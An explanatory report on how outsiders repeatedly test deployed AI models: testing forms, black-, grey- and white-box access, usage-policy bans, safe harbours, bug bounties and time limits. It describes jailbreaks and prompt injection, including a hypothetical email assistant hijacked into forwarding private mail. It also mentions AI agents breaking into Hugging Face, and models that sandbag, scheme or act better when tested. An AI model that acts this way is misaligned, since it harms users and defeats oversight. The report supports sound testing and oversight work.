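# Repeated external testing of deployed AI models: how often, in what form and within what limits

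## What it means to challenge a deployed model repeatedly

In repeated external testing, people outside an AI company try more than once to find out how a deployed model can fail. A deployed model is one that customers or the public can already use, together with the protections around it. The developer is the company that trains the model and controls access to it. An external tester is any person or organization outside the developer that tests the model, invited or not, such as a university researcher, a hired security firm or a government institute.

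A challenge is an attempt by an external tester to show that a model or its protections fail, or that a claim about them is false. Testers usually work in rounds, which are bounded periods of testing. After each round, the developer may respond and another round may follow. A retest is a later round that checks whether the developer has fixed a reported failure.

### The model and the system around it

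A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn input text into output text. Customers almost always use the model as part of a system that also includes standing instructions the developer adds to each conversation, tools for browsing the web or running code, and safeguards. The safeguards, which are measures to prevent harmful use, include refusal training (extra training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests), filters on inputs and outputs, monitors that flag suspicious activity, and account controls such as suspension.

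Testing a model can lead to wrong conclusions about the system it is part of, and vice versa. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for examining one component in isolation and drawing a conclusion about the whole. A tester who has only the public product cannot reliably measure the underlying model's capabilities, for two reasons given in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The safeguards hide the upper end of the model's abilities, and rate limits (caps on how many requests an account may send in a given time) can leave the tester with too few results for statistical significance.

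Testing a model on its own, however many times, can also mislead, because it won't reveal faults in the product built around the model. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the institute found faults in the product's configuration that let malicious content enter or leave without triggering moderation.

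Testing before release differs from testing after it mainly in what the developer can still do with the results. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of testing, fixing and more testing that leads up to the decision to release. When Anthropic left UK AISI out of the pre-release testing of its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* noted that a later review could still find problems, but that the institute would miss the period when safeguards can change before launch. The cycle can continue after release, but users are exposed to any problems that haven't yet been fixed. Testers can then see the product as people actually use it, and many more of them can take part. Each kind of testing can also inform the other. In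 2024 NIST, the US standards agency, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave its AI institute access to major new models before and after their public release.

### Forms of external testing

| Form | Who starts it | What it examines | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent research | A researcher with an ordinary account | The public product | A paper or public report, which the developer is free to ignore |
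| Bug bounty | The developer, by open call or invitation | Failures within published rules | Individual reports, with payment for those that qualify |
| Contracted red teaming | The developer, which hires specialists | Particular safeguards | Working attacks and a list of repairs |
| Audit | Usually the developer, sometimes at the demand of customers, insurers or the law | A system or company, against stated criteria | A conclusion and the reasons for it |
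| Government institute's test | The institute and the developer, by agreement | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | Findings for the developer and the government, sometimes a public summary |
| Regulator's evaluation | A public authority, under powers that vary by jurisdiction | Compliance with a legal duty | Evidence for an enforcement decision |
| Incident investigation | The developer or an authority, after something has gone wrong | Records and behaviour around one event | An account of causes |

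Independent research is the only form of testing in the table that needs nobody's invitation or authority. In a 2024 post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues credited it with uncovering model weaknesses in languages with little training text and a wide range of jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent). They also noted that developers' terms of service often prohibited such research.

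In a bug bounty, the developer decides in advance which failures count, so large rewards attract testers but steer them towards those failures. *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a public programme that covers cases in which an outsider's text hijacks a user's AI agent, meaning a model that takes actions such as browsing or sending messages. The hijacking must work at least 50% of the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, though OpenAI runs private campaigns for some of them. *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one that pays $50,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, here one that defeats a whole predefined biosafety challenge. Entrants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI offers more for security flaws, up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000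 with bonuses*.

Red teaming is testing in which people or programs act as adversaries and look for failures. It can form part of almost any row of the table; when it is contracted, the developer picks and pays the adversaries. VentureBeat reported that before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in 2025, sixteen researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety submitted 110 attack attempts, sixteen of which exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. These results are more useful for finding things to repair than for estimating how often an ordinary user would meet a failure, because the researchers were trying to cause failures. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) separates red teaming from expert probing, in which specialists try realistic tasks of their own and judge how much the model would help a novice.

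An audit is a structured check of a system or company against stated criteria, ending in a conclusion. A red teamer can prove that a jailbreak exists by finding one, but an auditor has to judge whether the developer's claim holds and say how confident a sceptical reader should be in that verdict. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to see governance records, interview staff and examine models that the company uses only internally, none of which a test of the public product would cover.

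Government institutes have so far tested models by voluntary agreement. UK AISI says it works with developers to inform governments about AI's risks and to help the developers strengthen their systems. A regulator has a legal mandate, but the mandate does not by itself give it access to a model's internals. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classifies investigations by how much of the system the investigator can access. Its typical example of an investigator who sees only inputs, outputs and outward behaviour is an external regulator, who needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model to examine anything more.

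Even invited investigators can run short of time. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI-hosting platform Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers, two of them from the evaluation nonprofit METR, went to OpenAI to investigate. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a newer arrangement that places assessors inside the developer for longer stays.

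### Why one round is not enough

The simplest reason to repeat tests is that the system being tested changes. Developers adjust models and the software around them, and users find new uses for both. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. The models covered by bounty programmes change too. OpenAI's biosafety programme dropped GPT-5.5 from its scope after July 27, 2026 and kept only GPT-5.6, and a clean result on the older model is weak evidence about the newer one.

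Attacks also change, sometimes within a single engagement. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the institute in the 2024 agreements, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought nobody could exploit them. After further analysis, its team combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report. Automation speeds up this process. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a system, built by government testers, that repeatedly refined a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

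Repairs need checking because a developer can block the reported example without fixing the underlying weakness. Anthropic describes one universal jailbreak that led it to restructure its safeguards instead of blocking only that exploit. Only further attacks can show whether such a change works. From May 2025 through the release of GPT-5 in August, UK AISI repeatedly probed OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI strengthened them between rounds. This work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI reported that, by the end, finding a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags.

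Real adversaries do not stop after one try, and the usual argument is that testers should not either. Those flags complicate that argument, because each try may alert a monitor, and enough alerts can get an adversary's account banned. OpenAI had switched off account bans for UK AISI, so the institute could persist in a way that an attacker with one account could not. Attackers who can open new accounts are less constrained.

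Both developers said on the same day, in posts about their own partnerships, that sustained work finds more than a single evaluation does. Neither compared a long engagement with a short one on the same system. The CAISI episode is better evidence because the extra analysis there changed the finding.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

With black-box access, a tester can send inputs to the model and read its outputs but cannot see the computation in between. An ordinary account gives this kind of access, and most current third-party evaluations use it.

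With grey-box access, a tester also sees some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, but cannot inspect the whole model or train it further.

With white-box access, a tester can see the model's weights and activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer) and can fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples). This level of access allows the deepest analysis, but a leak would also harm the developer most.

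Sources classify borderline cases of access differently, most of all for grey-box. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Brundage and colleagues count seeing this reasoning as grey-box access, while Charnock and colleagues, who also propose three broader access levels (AL1 to AL3), allow it under black-box. *AI Forensics* uses grey-box to mean having the deployment records, such as logs, system prompts and traces of the agent's actions, but not the model's internals. Readers therefore need to know what the tester could see in order to interpret a claim of "grey-box testing".

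The labels also leave out much that helps a tester. For example, Anthropic gave government testers versions of its models without protections, and direct access to the scores that its filters assign. With the scores, a tester can see whether the latest rewording of a message came closer to getting through and search in that direction, instead of learning only that a filter blocked it.

### Six limits, and one invented failure

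Six things limit how much an external tester can learn:

- permission, meaning whether the terms of use, a contract or the law allow the test;
- depth of access, from black-box to white-box, along with documents and configurations;
- the number of attempts, which rate limits restrict hour by hour and a query budget (the total number of requests or tokens a tester may use) restricts for a whole round;
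- time, both the length of a round and the wait before the next one;
- money, for computing, staff and specialists;
- control over publication, meaning who decides what the public learns and when.

In a hypothetical case, a university researcher tests an AI assistant that can read its user's email and send replies. She sends a test account a message with an instruction hidden in its text. The assistant reads the message and forwards private emails to a stranger.

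The tester has to consider permission before she has any result worth reporting. If the terms of use forbid attacks on safeguards, the developer may suspend her account halfway through, which would also interrupt any other research that depends on it. She goes ahead, and six of the twenty tries that the rate limit allows her that afternoon succeed. Under a rule like OpenAI's 50% threshold for hijacked agents, a 30% success rate could earn her nothing, although a flaw that leaks mail three times in ten is plainly serious.

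Her report can describe only the symptom, because with black-box access she cannot tell whether a filter missed the hidden instruction or the product had no filter at that point. The developer's engineers can check the logs, and they find the cause in a day. They ask her to say nothing until they have fixed the problem, and in the meantime the assistant's users don't know about it. As an uninvited researcher, she is free to refuse. If she had joined a private bounty and signed its non-disclosure agreement, she might have had to agree.

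Three weeks later the developer announces a repair. She resends the same twenty messages, and none succeeds. This is good evidence that the old wording no longer works as it did, but much weaker evidence that the flaw is gone. If the repair had only cut the success rate from 30% to 5%, twenty independent tries would still all fail about 36% of the time. The new filter may also block little beyond her original phrasing, so she would want to send several hundred messages using paraphrases, other languages and attachments. That would take weeks and incur usage fees, and her grant covered one round.

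The developer could run the larger test itself, quickly and with full access, but outsiders would have to trust its report of the result. If the outside tester finds the money and starts the following month, the developer may already have replaced the model behind the assistant. In that case, her first twenty retests would apply to a product that is no longer available, and she would need a new baseline on the replacement before she could say whether the repair still worked.

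## Testing without an invitation: terms of use, suspensions and safe harbours

The university researcher with the email assistant needed to run several hundred more attacks to find out whether the repair had worked. The first one would break most large developers' rules. AI developers publish usage policies, which list what customers may not do with a model. Breaking the usage policy also breaches the terms of service, the contract that governs the account, so the developer can close the account or sue the customer.

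### From a forbidden prompt to a closed account

OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid uninvited attacks on their safeguards, but they set different limits. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective November 20, forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards", in the same list as harassment and weapons development. The changelog for that version lists other changes, so the ban is probably older. OpenAI allows "model evaluation and benchmarking" but does not explain how this differs from safety testing. A researcher who measures how often a model refuses a standard set of harmful questions could be doing either.

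Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids jailbreaking and prompt injection (planting instructions in text that the model will read) "without prior authorization from Anthropic". Because this rule restricts methods, someone who asks ordinary questions and records biased answers does not obviously break it, but OpenAI could call the same work unsolicited safety testing.

Software may flag a tester's forbidden prompt before any person reads it. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), the company scans activity with blocklists, classifiers (models that sort text into categories) and reasoning models, and its staff may review what these flag. Privacy settings don't necessarily prevent scanning. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many developers' models, warns that some classifiers check prompts in transit, even when nobody stores the customer's data.

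The usual first penalty is a warning. OpenAI lists attempts to bypass safeguards among its reasons for sending one, and continued violations can lead to permanent closure of the account. Anthropic may warn users or slow, limit, suspend or end their access. It adds that running into a block does not by itself indicate a violation, which may reassure people who trigger a filter by accident but is little help to testers who do so deliberately.

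Penalties can also affect a tester's colleagues. Organizations that build on OpenAI's models can label each of their users with a "safety identifier". In guidance for GPT-5, OpenAI said that after a clear violation it would block that identifier from all future requests to the model, and that it could not currently unblock identifiers individually. After repeated violations, the whole organization, such as a university department, could lose access.

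A suspended tester can appeal, and OpenAI reverses the penalty if the appeal succeeds. But the appeal process exists to correct mistakes, and OpenAI wants appellants to explain why its decision was wrong. A tester who deliberately attacked a safeguard can explain her purpose, but she still broke the policy.

Legal action is the least likely of these risks. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) identifies two US laws that a developer might use against testers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil suits over access to a computer without authorization or beyond what the owner authorized. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows suits over bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Both laws have caused trouble for security researchers, but the paper gives no example of an AI developer suing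 someone for testing a model. The closest case it cites is the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, in which OpenAI argued in its defence that the newspaper's research into the model amounted to hacking.

Since 2022 the US Department of Justice has had a policy against charging people for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop a company from suing, and a study of a model's biased or dangerous answers may not count as security research. Similarly, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) pointed out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that Congress had encouraged bug bounties and protections for security research but not yet for AI safety research.

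### Why repetition raises the risk

One odd prompt can pass for curiosity, but sending several hundred rewordings of the same forbidden request is recognisably jailbreak development.

Developers and cloud companies look for signs of repeated misuse. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, says it monitors for recurring content and behaviour that suggest misuse. In a 2024 report, OpenAI described an automated system that tracks each account's history of violations and sends warnings. It also considers past violations when choosing a penalty. A tester who stops after one success is therefore less likely to be penalised than one who repeats the attack often enough to estimate how reliably it works.

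She can't safely spread the work across accounts either. Anthropic forbids using multiple accounts to generate "identical or similar inputs" that break its policy. It also forbids banned users from returning through another account, and a colleague who lends her an account after a ban breaks the rule too. If she loses her account after the first round, somebody else has to run the retest, and any difference in their methods will make the two results harder to compare.

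The best-documented case of a tester being suspended involves Midjourney, an image generator. An artist tested it and found what he and a co-author called a "visual plagiarism problem", and Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or justification. Longpre and colleagues report that suspensions without refunds quickly cost hundreds of dollars, and that bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. Midjourney wrote in its terms that if users knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

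The same group also knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders cannot check how many suspensions there were or what caused them. They said OpenAI's enforcement was often lax.

Testers may change their behaviour even if suspensions are rare. In informal discussions, researchers described choosing milder topics, such as text attacks rather than images or tool use, and sharing sensitive findings only with close contacts. Many waited to see what happened to others before starting. Longpre and colleagues warn that these discussions may understate the effect because they left out people whom the rules had deterred altogether. If researchers avoid the most dangerous subjects, a lack of published failures there is weak evidence that the safeguards work.

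### The 2024 survey and its two safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise not to suspend or sue testers who act in good faith and follow stated rules. Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers in early 2024 to find out which offered one.

| Developer | Legal protection for testers | Reasons given for blocking a user | Appeal against penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and some academic safety research | None found | Yes |
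| Anthropic | Security research only | None found | None found |
| Google | None found | Some | None found |
| Meta | Security research only | None found | None found |
| Inflection | None found | Some | Yes |
| Midjourney | None found | None found | Yes |
| Cohere | No formal promise, but permission for adversarial testing if the tester reports harmful outputs | None found | None found |

OpenAI added the part about academic safety research after reading an early draft of the proposal, though the authors still found the addition's scope ambiguous. Anthropic and Meta reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith, so their promises offer little assurance to a tester whose findings embarrass them.

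Much of the research focused on Meta's Llama models because anyone could download the weights. A tester who runs a model on her own computer has no account that the developer can suspend, but her results don't cover the safeguards around a deployed product.

The proposal included separate promises about lawsuits and account suspensions. Under the legal safe harbour, the developer would treat good-faith research as authorized, waive any conflicting terms and not sue under either statute. Testers would stay within scope, avoid harming users, leave other people's data alone, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The developer would not be the sole judge of good faith. It could not promise immunity from criminal law, and in some places generating certain images is a crime whatever the purpose.

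The technical safe harbour protects testers from account suspensions and other restrictions. It matters more for repeated testing than the legal one, because a tester without an account cannot run another round of tests even if nobody sues her. In one version, universities or nonprofits vet researchers, give them traceable access keys and take responsibility for any misuse. In another, vetting happens only after a suspension, when an independent reviewer hears the researcher's appeal.

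The paper's appendix combines advance registration with appeals:

1. The researcher registers her name, institution, access key, sensitive topics and timetable.
2. If software flags her account, the developer compares the activity with her registration.
3. If she belongs to a recognized institution, her prompts fit the plan and she has followed the disclosure rules, the developer can exempt her.
4. If it is still worried, it can suspend the account, but it must give its reasons to her organization or supervisor.
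5. She can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a deadline of perhaps 30 days.

Thirty days might be fair to both sides and still be too slow for a retest of a model that changes often.

### What approval can buy in 2026

A year after the proposal, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators. OpenAI's and Anthropic's current policies still begin with a ban and make exceptions for people the company approves. The 2024 survey did not cover xAI, and its entries for Google and Meta are too old to show what those companies allow now.

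An OpenAI exception applies only to the approved partner, use and conditions, and may require written terms. The policy uses national security and law enforcement as its example and does not mention academic research as a ground for an exception.

Anthropic has two programmes through which users can apply for adjusted safeguards, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. These help a security professional who wants Claude to help test her own company's network. They do not clearly authorize her to attack Claude's safeguards, since the general ban on jailbreaking without permission still applies. In explaining the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic says it assesses users as well as prompts because much legitimate security work looks exactly like an attack, and the difference is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Until it can better limit access to known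 good actors, Anthropic expects to block even penetration testing, the authorized hacking of a client's systems.

Researcher access programmes are an older route and can offer free credits or deeper access to a model. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues found that such programmes often did not tell rejected applicants of the decision, and that researchers believed contacts inside OpenAI improved their chances. They also emailed OpenAI to ask about research exemptions from its usage policy and got no reply. Credits help pay for testing, but a researcher still needs to know whether she could lose her account for using them in a jailbreak study.

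A tester who reaches a model through another company's service may have to satisfy both that company and the model's provider. OpenRouter offers to approve red teaming in advance and coordinate it with the provider. A customer who red teams without approval risks being banned by the provider or from OpenRouter altogether. OpenAI requires services to get its approval to give others direct access to its models.

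### HackerOne's standard promise and coordinated disclosure

HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organizations, has tried to turn the legal half of the 2024 proposal into a standard text. It launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on January 20, 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). Organizations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized and not to take legal action over it. They also grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service and support the researcher if a third party brings a claim. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the text built on the Justice Department's policy and the company's earlier safe harbour for security research.

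HackerOne's new safe harbour text covers safety bypasses and unintended outputs, which the older one did not clearly cover. HackerOne recommends that a company not decide alone whether a tester acted in good faith, and says that protection, once it applies, cannot be removed retroactively. Both points address complaints from 2024. But organizations have to opt in, and adopting the safe harbour does not change which systems a programme covers. HackerOne's published commitments do not specifically cover account suspensions, so a tester might be safe from a lawsuit and still lose her access.

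A company can be a HackerOne customer without adopting the platform's AI safe harbour. Anthropic is a customer, and a May 2026 record of a disclosure programme it had closed (Anthropic, 2026) shows the older safe harbour in force and the AI field blank. The record does not show what applies in the replacement programme.

A safe harbour also needs a procedure for reporting what testers find. In coordinated disclosure, the tester reports a flaw privately, allows an agreed time to fix it, and may then publish. The recommendations HackerOne cites as behind its safe harbour include *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and others on flaw disclosure for general-purpose AI.

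Coordination is harder for AI products because several companies may share responsibility for one failure. A researcher who finds a flaw in an email assistant built on another firm's model may not know which firm can fix it. HackerOne's safe harbour applies only to systems that the adopting organization owns or controls, so a promise from the assistant's maker would not bind the model's developer, which could still suspend the account behind the product.

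### Bounties and the right to come back

Bug bounties give outsiders the clearest permission to attack safeguards, but the company controls what they test and usually what they publish. Participants in both Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) look for universal jailbreaks in biology. In July 2026 OpenAI turned its programme from a fixed campaign into a continuing one.

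| | Anthropic, model safety | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 campaign | OpenAI, continuing programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Jailbreaks of its filters that yield detailed answers to harmful biological questions | One prompt that gets GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop to answer five biosafety questions without triggering moderation | Universal jailbreaks of frontier models, from GPT-5.6 onwards |
| Eligibility | Accepted applicants | Vetted specialists and accepted applicants | Accepted applicants; those from the earlier campaign need not reapply |
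| Duration | Ongoing | Applications April 23 to June 22, 2026; testing until July 27 | Ongoing |
| Top reward | $35,000 | $25,000, later $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Confidentiality | Non-disclosure agreement, including repaired flaws | Non-disclosure agreement on prompts, outputs, findings and communications | Non-disclosure agreement |

None of these programmes explicitly promises a retest, though Anthropic's comes closest in practice. Participants can report at any time and get free access to a version that reflects the latest public model and filters, so they can repeat an old attack after a repair. But Anthropic does not promise to tell them when it has made the repair. It pays for "novel" jailbreaks, so it is unclear whether a tester would be paid for showing that an old one still works with small changes.

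OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) took applications for only three weeks, and the GPT-5.5 campaign also had an end date. OpenAI's move to a continuing programme removes one obstacle to repeat testing, because accepted testers can now stay from one model to the next. But the continuing programme dropped GPT-5.5 at the end of July, so a tester who had broken that model could not use the programme to check a fix in August.

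The reward rules also discourage replication. Both fixed campaigns reserved the top prize for the first universal jailbreak. A second tester who confirmed the finding could get at most a smaller, discretionary award, although her result would be better evidence than the first tester's report alone.

Participants in Anthropic's programme may say that it exists and that they belong to it. Anthropic may publish the data they submit, but they need consent to describe any jailbreak they found, even after Anthropic has fixed it. The public may therefore never learn that a fix failed. OpenAI's agreement for the GPT-5.5 campaign restricts disclosure of findings just as broadly.

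Anthropic has opened a separate HackerOne channel for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 and drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4. One part of the score is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique, and a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero on that part. This makes sense as an estimate of immediate danger, but if repairs or rewards came to depend on the score, a tester who kept her finding confidential would lower its priority.

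### Would a safe harbour protect attackers?

One objection to a safe harbour is that it would protect the people the rules are meant to stop, because a researcher testing whether a model will supply a dangerous biological protocol can send the same words as an attacker who wants the protocol.

Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on the tester's conduct, judged afterwards. Someone who broke the law or published a dangerous exploit without following the disclosure rules could not claim it. This works well for lawsuits, because a court has time to decide whether the tester acted in good faith, but less well for account suspensions, because the model may already have given an attacker usable instructions by the time bad faith is established.

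Advance registration deals with this better, and developers already use a form of it. Anthropic's security bounty requires testers to create accounts with HackerOne email addresses and label their traffic. A developer that can recognize a tester's account can choose not to suspend it. Deciding who may register is difficult. The 2024 proposal's criterion, affiliation with a recognized institution, could have excluded the artist whose suspensions helped to motivate the proposal. Because the developer can identify registered testers, it could also treat their requests differently from those of ordinary customers.

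Outside vetting would reduce the developer's power to pick friendly testers. A university that is held responsible for misuse has good reason to check its applicants, though it may also turn down risky but useful projects. The developer could still choose only a few partners or leave out its critics, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute post, the same group argued that current enforcement discourages honest researchers from studying weaknesses that attackers exploit anyway. The argument is persuasive for attackers who ignore the terms, but even they lose accounts and time when they are suspended. The 2024 paper calls for more empirical work on the trade-off, and without that work nobody can say how much misuse a well-run safe harbour would allow.

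The objection about misuse is strongest in biology, where a single successful test can produce something dangerous. It is much weaker for tests for biased answers, or for whether an assistant leaks emails planted in the tester's own account. A blanket ban on unsolicited safety testing covers all of these tests, but the risk of misuse does not justify banning them equally.

Some disputes also need an independent reviewer. After a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that some had not come from the model and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources, according to SecurityWeek. Anthropic may well have been right, since it could compare the claim with its own usage records. A reviewer with access to the same records could have checked that conclusion, so the public would not have had to choose between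 the researcher's word and the company's.

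## Testing by agreement: depth of access and time allowed

An invited tester can attack a model's safeguards without risking her account, because the developer has agreed to the attack. But the developer also decides what she may examine and for how long. Charnock and colleagues divide what she receives into access to the model, information about it, and time. They write mainly about tests for dangerous capabilities before release, but someone who retests a deployed model needs the same things.

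### What a developer can hand over

Invited testers may get versions of the model that customers never see. One is a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. With it, testers can usually find out whether the public product had the knowledge to answer a request it refused. They may also get checkpoints (copies saved during training) and a switch that turns off the filters, so they can measure how much protection the filters add.

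Information from the developer helps an external tester interpret her results. If she can read the developer's standing instructions to the model, known as the system prompt, she can check whether they caused a refusal. If she knows how the company ran its own tests, she can examine areas they did not cover.

A developer can also give outside groups information instead of access. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI fine-tuned it to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outside groups had the equipment to repeat this, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to assess its methods and results. The review took several weeks and led to changes in the fine-tuning. Reviewers can catch a flawed method this way, but all the measurements still come from the developer's own experiments.

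Sometimes the tester gets only an assurance from the developer. OpenAI, for example, told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such an assurance is some comfort to a tester who fears missing something obvious, but she can't check it.

More of one part of access does not fully make up for less of another. Charnock and colleagues give the example of backdoors, hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off. These are very hard to find by querying a model, even for a tester who has the model's whole training dataset. Deeper access also takes longer to use, so testers can do rather little with it in three days.

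### The three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into access levels. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries to the model, checkpoints and helpful-only versions; chain of thought; filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the tester's own data; control over how the model picks words; word probabilities; filter responses | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards a goal the tester defines; direct access to the filters |
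| Information | System prompt; tools; sensitive topics in the training data; safeguards and their measured performance; statements about internal tests | Detailed methods of internal tests; run-time settings; non-public tool configurations | Contents of the datasets; full internal reports and transcripts; filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
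| Might suit | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk | A large jump in capability | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

AL1 gives a tester far more access than a paying customer gets, but it supports only basic assurance. She can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so what she finds depends heavily on her skill at prompting. She will probably catch the obvious failures. Even this level of access is a risk for the developer, because a malicious tester could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack.

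At AL2 a tester can directly measure some things she would otherwise have to estimate from repeated samples. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question wrongly 2% of the time. If she can see the model's word probabilities, she can read off the 2% from a single query, whereas a hundred sampled answers would include no wrong ones about 13% of the time. The gain is smaller for long answers, because the same error can be worded in many ways. Fine-tuning also helps, by bringing out abilities that the model's safety training has suppressed. But researchers have used word probabilities to work out parts of a model's architecture, and criminals could use a leaked record of which attacks got past the filters.

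AL3 adds access to the model's internal computations, including gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would change the output. A tester can use these to look for internal signs of deception or of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly on a test. On models with public weights, testers have used such methods to uncover harmful behaviours that prompting missed. Charnock and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried them on a closed model. They would probably work there too, since closed models are built in much the same way, but nobody had shown how much they would add. AL3 also carries the greatest risk of theft, because activations and gradients make it easier to reverse-engineer the model and perhaps recover its weights.

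The levels are partly an attempt to interpret the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't say what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to the code's "best practice", AL2 to its "state of the art" and AL3 to its "more innovative" methods, though they acknowledge that other readings are possible. They think developers could offer AL2 now without serious security risks.

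A minor update warrants less testing than a large jump in capability, but someone has to judge the size of the change before running the tests that would measure it. The developer will usually make that judgement, and so will also decide how closely outsiders examine the model. Developers and testers could avoid this by using AL1 as a first screen and agreeing in advance which results would trigger a deeper round.

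### How long testers have had

Under the EU code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. Testers have often had much less. Apollo Research, which specializes in testing models for deception, and UK AISI each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Charnock and colleagues mention assessments of more than 20 business days in their paper's summary, but in their fuller discussion they write that no company appears to have given more than 20.

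In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, developers reported widely varying practices. OpenAI said the longest continuous access it gave an outside evaluator to its o3 model was more than two weeks. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI claimed more than three weeks but chose not to name its testers, so outsiders can't confirm this with them. xAI said it had commissioned no outside testing before release.

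These figures are for 2025 models and predate OpenAI's embedded assessors. Writing in January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still found that testers rarely had more than a few weeks and often had only days, whereas certification in aviation takes months.

Testers with one to three weeks mostly have to rely on what they already have, such as public benchmarks and familiar attacks. They usually can't build a new test for the specific model, or repeat one that failed for technical reasons. These limits matter when a result is hard to interpret, as in Apollo's tests of Sonnet 4.5. The model rarely deceived anyone, but Apollo was concerned that this might reflect evaluation awareness, meaning that the model recognized the tests and behaved better because of them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that full reports and transcripts from a developer's own tests could help to tell good behaviour from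 evaluation awareness, though a tester with less than a week would struggle to read them.

But longer windows can delay a release, and the developer has to supervise the testers. The developer may also keep changing the model during those 20 business days, so that the tested version differs from the one it releases. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days. A 20-business-day window would take up about a quarter of that.

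When a test has to be short, the report should say so. Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion for a low-assurance audit that begins "Within our three-week evaluation using API access" (an API lets programs send requests to the model). A reader can then see that a finding of no danger is based on three weeks of queries.

### When access is limited by both time and rate

Developers can limit sensitive access by time as well as by depth. The tester's credentials expire on an agreed date, and until then a server caps the number of requests they can send. Gomez and colleagues list this time-bounded, rate-limited access as one of three ways to let auditors use sensitive material, along with tiered access and closed rooms.

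In OpenAI's testing of o3, Apollo looked for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend, while METR and others tested for different dangers. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that testers had higher quotas than ordinary customers but still faced explicit caps.

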